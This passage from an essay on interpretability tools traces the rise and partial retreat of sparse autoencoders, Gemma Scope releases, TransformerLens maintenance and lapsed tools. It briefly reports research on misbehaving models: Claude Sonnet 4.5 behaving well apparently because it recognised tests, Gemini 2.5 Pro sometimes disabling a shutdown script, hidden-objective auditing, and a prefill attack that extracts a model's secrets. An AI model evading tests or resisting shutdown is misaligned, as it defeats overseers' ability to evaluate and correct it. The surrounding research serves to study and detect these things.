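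The question-mark latent is a small example of how this works. The team sorted the latents by how differently they behaved on the two collections and read the descriptions at the top of the list. The SAE gave them a possible explanation they hadn't thought of, which they could check by reading the data. Such an explanation can be useful even if the latent is imprecise, because a person tests it before relying on it. If the aim is to understand the data, the SAE doesn't have to come from the model under study. Smith and colleagues suggest using a small model with good SAEs to inspect a dataset before training something on a larger model.

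A more ambitious example is an auditing game that Marks and his colleagues described in 2025, in which investigators look for an objective hidden in a model. Methods based on SAEs at first seemed the best available, but semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, also proved a good baseline. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and others had realised. SAEs may still have an advantage when an auditor has the model's weights but not its training data, as is usual for outsiders studying an open model.

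In a similar, earlier case, Marks's team used an SAE to remove bias from a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. The team identified the SAE latents related to gender and switched them off, without needing any examples labelled by gender. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, which makes him less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thinks the approach could matter where nobody can collect data that separates the unwanted cue from the intended one. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

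Another participant compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. Both are good for a first look but often draw boundaries in odd places, and a supervised method will probably do better once the researcher has a hypothesis. This comparison fits the evidence well, but it leaves open whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than cheaper ways of exploring, such as semantic search or questioning the model. Researchers have made far fewer careful comparisons for discovery than for probing and steering, partly because it's hard to score an idea that nobody had in advance.

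### Why researchers used SAEs anyway

Low cost can't fully explain the popularity of SAEs. For a classification task, linear probes and SAE probes both need activations and labelled examples, but an SAE probe also needs an SAE. Free downloads make this extra step easy, but don't remove it. Someone who chose only by time and money would have used linear probes and usually got better results.

The dates don't fit either, because researchers were investing heavily in SAEs while they still had to train their own. Kantamneni and colleagues credit two papers from 2023 with starting the wave of SAE research, and their timeline lists six SAE designs that had appeared by the time Google released Gemma Scope at the end of July 2024.

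One reason was probably the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Smith and colleagues write that the large investment made most sense if SAEs had a chance of doing so. Marks thinks many people saw them as a step towards a complete and accurate account of what a model computes, which might let someone check the model for anything dangerous. In terms of the invented example, these researchers saw a small chance of a very large benefit, rather than a choice between 12 points and 5. A linear probe offered nothing comparable because it only finds what someone has already thought of.

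Academic incentives also favoured SAEs. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability papers can get published for a new method alone, without showing that it is useful, and that many lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives. Researchers can redesign many parts of an SAE and try to improve its easily computed reconstruction score, whereas a linear probe gives them little to redesign. This could have kept the number of SAE papers growing even if nobody outside the field used the results. Orgad and colleagues also say that people outside the field rarely adopt methods that require specialised libraries, especially if something simpler exists. Convenience may therefore matter more to those users than to interpretability researchers.

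Releases had a clearer effect on which models and SAEs people studied. Wu and colleagues say they preferred models with ready-trained SAEs to save on training. They left out Gemma 2 27B because no list of concept descriptions was public, although Google had published SAEs for it. Kantamneni and colleagues chose one SAE for part of their work because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. All the main comparisons here used Gemma 2, at least in part. Researchers can apparently choose an SAE because it has a dashboard, even when nobody has shown that it's the best one for the task.

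The worry about convenience is therefore partly right. Releases don't seem to have created the enthusiasm for SAEs, but they directed it towards a few models and made it easy to produce latents with plausible descriptions. When researchers can already name and label a concept, SAEs have so far added little to simpler methods for detecting it or steering towards it. SAEs are more informative for exploring a dataset or model without labels, though simpler methods have matched them in several of the cases tested.

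The same releases made the mistake easier to discover. The main negative tests appeared within about eight months of Gemma Scope, and all of them used it. Jørgensen and Hansen were able to use the same public SAEs to respond to *AxBench*, and their experiments for most of the Stack Exchange sites each took less than a day on one graphics card. By contrast, Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't determine why Anthropic's SAE probes had beaten the baseline, because they didn't have access to Anthropic's dataset. Without published SAEs, each group would have had to train its own, and critics could have blamed any poor result on the training.

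## Which tools outlast the questions they were built for

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its basic research on SAEs, which had done badly against simpler methods. Nine months later the same team released Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. SAEs may have become useful for something other than their original purpose, or the team may have already done so much work on them that it was easy to release more.

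### What counts as outlasting

A tool outlasts its question if researchers use it in new work for a purpose other than the one it was built for. Regular updates aren't enough to show this, because a maintainer can keep a library running for people who only rerun old studies. A tool that finds a new use also isn't necessarily informative, since researchers can apply a weak method to a second question and still learn little.

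Applying the test only to tools that are still in use can give the wrong answer. Suppose researchers released 20 tools five years ago, 15 that suit many purposes and 5 specialised ones, and people still use three of the versatile tools and one of the specialised ones. The survival rate is 20% for both groups, so versatility made no difference. But three of the four surviving tools are versatile, so anyone who looked only at those four could conclude that versatility helped them last.

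Nobody has compiled such a list for interpretability, so the cases below are better for showing how tools survive or fail than for estimating how often they do.

### Google DeepMind's decisions on SAEs

In spring 2024, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team hoped SAEs would lead to a readable description of any activation. It released the first Gemma Scope that summer.

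The team changed course on 26 March 2025, according to a dated list of posts by Kramár, one of its members. Smith and colleagues wrote then that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but that they would keep them as one tool among others. They said that an especially important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's core problems, could bring them back to SAE research. In the meantime, they planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and the differences between two versions of a model.

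They also advised people who kept working on SAEs to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. One fault they singled out is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some relevant examples because a more specific latent activates instead. They thought Matryoshka SAEs had made real progress on this, and the team later used the Matryoshka technique to train Gemma Scope 2.

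In its 16 September 2025 technical paper on the second suite, Google DeepMind describes the release as a response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to trace circuits and explain particular behaviours. The team was interested in large-scale circuit analysis and in debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". In its list of open problems, it asks other researchers to find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines, which is an unusual request from the makers of such an expensive release.

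Google DeepMind's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now chose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. To measure progress, it recommended proxy tasks, which have clear results on today's models and should help researchers understand future ones. The auditing game described earlier is one example.

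Google DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers have skills that carry over to this work. They know how to read and change a model's internals, and they are used to testing rival explanations of confusing behaviour. They also have tools, such as SAEs, for noticing things that nobody thought to look for. The team says that in the first six months after the 2023 paper that made SAEs popular, it learned little about whether they could give a readable description of any activation, because it was measuring reconstruction and sparsity. It learned much more once it tried to use SAEs for something.

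The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team there took the difference in activations between two prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this one subtraction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the statement came out, Nanda said that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this problem. But the subtraction depends on access to activations, so code written for reverse-engineering would still have been useful.

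Some of the team's own work doesn't use model internals. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they investigated no further. Google DeepMind recommends trying such simple methods before anything more elaborate.

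But how easy a method is to use depends on what other people have released. Google DeepMind says that researchers who already have trained cross-layer transcoders, and can easily generate attribution graphs from them, should treat these graphs as a standard tool. Opening a finished graph is a simple first step, though training the transcoders could never be one. Gemma Scope 2 was released later, on 19 December.

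### New uses or earlier investment

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling work on hallucinations, hidden secrets and safer training. These are the best candidates for uses beyond its original purpose.

The hallucination study found latents that seem to be active on names the model knows facts about, and others on names it doesn't know. Strengthening or weakening them could make the model invent an answer to a question it would have declined, or decline one it could have answered. The researchers weren't looking for these latents, so the study passes the test, though Google DeepMind says it mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it showed about hallucinations.

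The safer-training work is a clearer case of SAEs serving a purpose other than describing every activation. Sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove from the data but don't want the model to learn. The researchers used SAEs to find directions in the activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts, then removed those directions during fine-tuning. This helped prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

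The evidence for using SAEs to extract a model's secret knowledge is weaker. Google DeepMind reports that the best method was a prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. SAEs can still be useful for this task.

Earlier work also seems to have made the second suite easier to produce. Google DeepMind adapted the training code and the tutorial from the first Gemma Scope, and trained its single-layer SAEs with the same division of work between machines. A new group would have had to start from nothing. The multi-layer models still needed new engineering. To save time, the team built each one from SAEs it had already trained on single layers, going from the earliest layer to the latest and skipping latents that nearly duplicated earlier ones.

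The two readings imply different things about newcomers. If only earlier investment kept SAEs going, groups without it should have stopped making them. Qwen's suite for developers is weak evidence against that, since it comes from one company. Showing that SAEs are useful for something also doesn't show that a simpler method would have done worse.

Both readings are probably partly right. People have found new uses for SAEs, mostly in exploring models, but these uses alone might not have justified the cost of the first suite. So the team could reasonably keep using SAEs and release more with its existing code, while advising others against putting more effort into basic SAE research.

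Researchers also haven't abandoned the founding question. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a forum post from December 2025, describes a continuing debate between pragmatic researchers and ambitious ones, who still want a full account of how networks work from the bottom up. For the ambitious group, the question remains open, so SAEs haven't outlasted it. Google DeepMind itself describes reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't ask others to stop.

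Others object to the pragmatic position itself. In *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum writer criticises keeping interpretability tools such as probes and SAEs while judging them by a chosen practical measure. Such a measure could mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which would do very well on a badly designed test but miss real deception. Without any practical measure, though, the team would again be improving reconstruction scores without knowing what they were good for, as it was in early 2024. A commenter on the statement objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance. If that also applies to interpretability, two years of practical tests may be too short a trial.

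### Who keeps TransformerLens going

The TransformerLens README still includes the library's founding purpose. It describes the field's goal as using a model's weights to work out the algorithms the model has learned. Nanda adds there that many important problems need only a small model and a notebook on a rented machine.

Nanda no longer works on TransformerLens. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, who is named with him in the library's recommended citation, asked software engineer Bryce Meyer to take over as primary maintainer. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had been doing the job part-time since April. He had nearly 15 years of software experience but had become closely involved in AI safety only in the previous nine months. TransformerLens had at least 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025, about one every two weeks.

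Meyer sought funding for this work through *transformerlens bridge funding*, a page on Manifund, where donors can support projects directly. He asked for $10,000 to work on TransformerBridge for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. He estimated that $30,000 would cover the library's upkeep for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months, and Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training a large suite of SAEs, but one commenter on Manifund counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library. They included projects by Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

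Meyer then had to step back, and Jonah Larson took over in February 2026. Larson, another software engineer, had worked with Meyer at a previous job and heard about TransformerLens from him. Both handovers therefore relied on a personal contact, and a library that hundreds of projects depend on might have stalled if Bloom or Meyer hadn't known the right person. But the maintainer evidently doesn't need to be an interpretability researcher, which makes a successor easier to find.

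TransformerLens passes the test more clearly than SAEs do. People have used it to collect activations for SAEs, to test circuit-finding methods with AutoCircuit and to teach. Callum McDougall, who created the ARENA course, wrote on the Manifund page that the library had been invaluable for the course. InterpLens, a newer visual debugger for models, also builds on it. These projects have different aims, but all need access to activations. The repository count is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which of the 500 projects are active or what they use the library for.

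However, much of the original software is being phased out. Larson plans to remove HookedTransformer, the old way of loading models, in the next major version. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the maintainers have already set aside its main acceptance tests because of a technical problem with the test system, so changes to it get almost no acceptance testing. Larson is also considering whether to drop the old hook names, which take effort to maintain. Researchers who want to rerun a 2023 study should record which version of the library it used.

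### Tools that lapsed

Lucid, a library that Google researchers released in 2018, does feature visualisation, which means producing an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron in a vision model. It ran on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and its maintainers didn't move it to the second. Other people rebuilt it for PyTorch, another framework, under the name Lucent, so the technique remained in use after Lucid itself had mostly fallen out of use.

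OpenAI Microscope, a website launched in 2020, showed images of this kind for the neurons of eight vision models. Visitors didn't have to install anything, so an outdated framework couldn't stop them from using it. But the models soon became old, and interpretability researchers turned mainly to language models. Chris Olah, whose team at OpenAI had worked on Microscope, left to help found Anthropic.

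In March 2024, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger, which let researchers trace a behaviour of GPT-2 small through its neurons, attention heads and SAE latents. Two months later, OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, which had built the tool. The circuit-tracing tools of 2025 do a similar job on newer models, so newcomers now have little reason to start with Transformer Debugger. Losing its team and being built for an old model probably both shortened its useful life, but it's hard to say which mattered more.

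Meyer removed HookedSAETransformer, a recently added component for SAEs, from TransformerLens at the last minute before version 2.0. He directed its users to SAELens, which specialised in SAEs.

| Tool | Probable reason for its decline | What continued elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid | Its framework became outdated | Feature visualisation, in Lucent |
| OpenAI Microscope | Researchers moved on to language models | A page for each unit, as on Neuronpedia |
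| Transformer Debugger | One small model, and its team broke up | Circuit tracing on newer models |
| HookedSAETransformer | A specialised library did the same job | The same functions, in SAELens |

TransformerLens has faced most of these problems. GPT-2 became outdated, the maintainers changed twice after Nanda left, and many researchers moved from circuits to SAEs. The library survived partly because other people could add models and take over the code. But it hasn't faced a change of framework, because open interpretability research has stayed on PyTorch. If that changed, the library might fall out of use, as Lucid did. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that its interpretability team used JAX, another Google framework, and had to find its own ways of saving and changing activations.

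### Techniques, interfaces and trained weights

In each of these cases, the idea lasted longer than the software. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist described in 2020, shows why. It takes the residual stream partway through a model and treats it as if it were the final one, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

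Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's last normalisation step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. In a made-up example, the top token for a prompt about the Space Needle is "the" after layer 4 and "Seattle" after layer 9. A researcher would look more closely at the layers in between.

The model already contains everything in the formula, so there's nothing to train. In HuggingFace's code, it takes one line for each type of model, where `h` is the saved residual stream:

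```python
scores = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h))  # GPT-2
scores = model.lm_head(model.model.norm(h))        # Llama
```

InterpLens offers the logit lens as one of its main features, but if the library disappeared, someone could rewrite the method in a few minutes. The logit lens will probably stay in use for as long as models have a residual stream and a final matrix that converts it to logits. Its long use is only weak evidence that it is reliable, because people may keep a method this easy to run even if they only use it for a quick first look. It can give misleading results when earlier layers represent information differently from the last one.

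The tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained adjustment at each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ are trained for one layer of one model. The idea transfers to other models as easily as the logit lens, but each model needs its own trained parameters. GPT-2 small needs $768^2 + 768 = 590{,}592$ parameters per layer, or about 7 million for all twelve layers. That is less than a tenth the size of the single Gemma Scope SAE described earlier, so most groups can train new ones. EleutherAI's *Interpretability* page lists a library that implements the tuned lens.

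Interfaces such as TransformerLens, NNsight and SAELens fall between techniques and trained weights in how long they stay useful. They can serve many models and questions, but only if someone keeps updating them as the software they depend on changes. The interfaces also change quickly. piwheels' *sae-lens* page lists five full releases of SAELens between 12 and 18 July 2025, including a new major version. Researchers may need to update an interface to load a new suite, and may then have to rewrite old code.

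SAEs depend the most on a particular model. The residual stream has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 2,560 in Gemma 3 4B, so an SAE trained on the first can't take activations from the second as input. Even if the lengths matched, the latents would be meaningless, because the same direction has different meanings in separately trained models. An SAE can sometimes be reused on a fine-tuned version of its model, as Google did for its chat models, but a new generation of models requires new SAEs.

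People may keep using an SAE after a newer model comes out. Researchers continued to use the first Gemma Scope, built for Gemma 2, after Gemma 3 appeared in March 2025. Anthropic's open circuit-tracing tools relied on Gemma Scope transcoders that May, and Jørgensen and Hansen used Gemma Scope SAEs for their steering experiments in 2026. But Google offered a full suite only for Gemma 2 until December 2025, so we can't infer from most of this period which model researchers would have preferred.

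The 2026 experiments are more informative because they came out after Gemma Scope 2 was available, though the work may have begun before then. Jørgensen and Hansen had a good reason to keep the old model, because they were responding to *AxBench*, which had used it, and a different model would have made the results harder to compare. An old suite can stay useful as a fixed reference for testing methods, much like the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Google still offers the original suite to Gemma 2 users in its documentation.

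A proper measurement would count the studies published since December 2025 that use each suite, and separate those that examine a model's behaviour from those that compare methods. If studies use the first suite mainly to compare methods, that new purpose will have replaced the one its SAEs were built for. Download counts, even where HuggingFace records them, can't distinguish between these uses.

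### Whether coding agents make libraries less necessary

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on request, could change how long interfaces last. Much of an interface's value comes from sparing researchers work that an agent can now do, such as looking up the layer names in GPT-2 and Llama, attaching hooks to each model and removing them afterwards. If an agent can do this in a few minutes, a lab might prefer a short script of its own to a library whose interface keeps changing. Google DeepMind mentions that researchers have already systematised some interpretability investigations enough that agents carry them out.

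But people also package libraries for agents as skills, which are written instructions that an agent reads when a task calls for them. In its skill *transformer-lens-interpretability*, Orchestra Research tells agents when to use TransformerLens, such as for activation patching, and calls it "the de facto standard library" for GPT-style models. A researcher who asks an agent to patch some activations but doesn't name a library may therefore get TransformerLens code. That code can end up in public repositories, where it makes the library look even more standard to the next person or agent.

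This skill still has few installs. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Transformer Lens Interpretability* page listed 668 in June 2026, and skills.sh's *transformer-lens-interpretability* page listed 321 for a copy in another collection. Some people may have installed a whole collection and never used this skill. The figures also don't show whether these users would have chosen TransformerLens anyway.

Agents can also help maintainers. Larson hopes to go beyond the Claude tool mentioned earlier and eventually fully automate the writing of TransformerLens adapters. If this works, the library could cover more models with less paid time and would depend less on finding maintainers like Meyer or Larson.

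Shared libraries are probably most worth keeping because they make mistakes easier to catch and fix. An agent can write a hook in seconds, but it can attach the hook in the wrong place as easily as a person can. Labs that each use their own script must find such mistakes separately, while a shared library has many users who can spot a mistake and a maintainer who can fix it for all of them. Libraries that only save typing should therefore lose more of their value to agents than libraries with good tests. Someone could check this by giving agents the same patching tasks with and without a library and counting the wrong results.

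Packaged instructions also go out of date. Orchestra Research last updated its skill around the end of 2025, before TransformerLens 3.0, and the skill still lists Meyer as the maintainer. An agent that follows it will probably load models through HookedTransformer, which still works in version 3. Unless someone updates the skill first, the agent's code will fail once Larson removes HookedTransformer.
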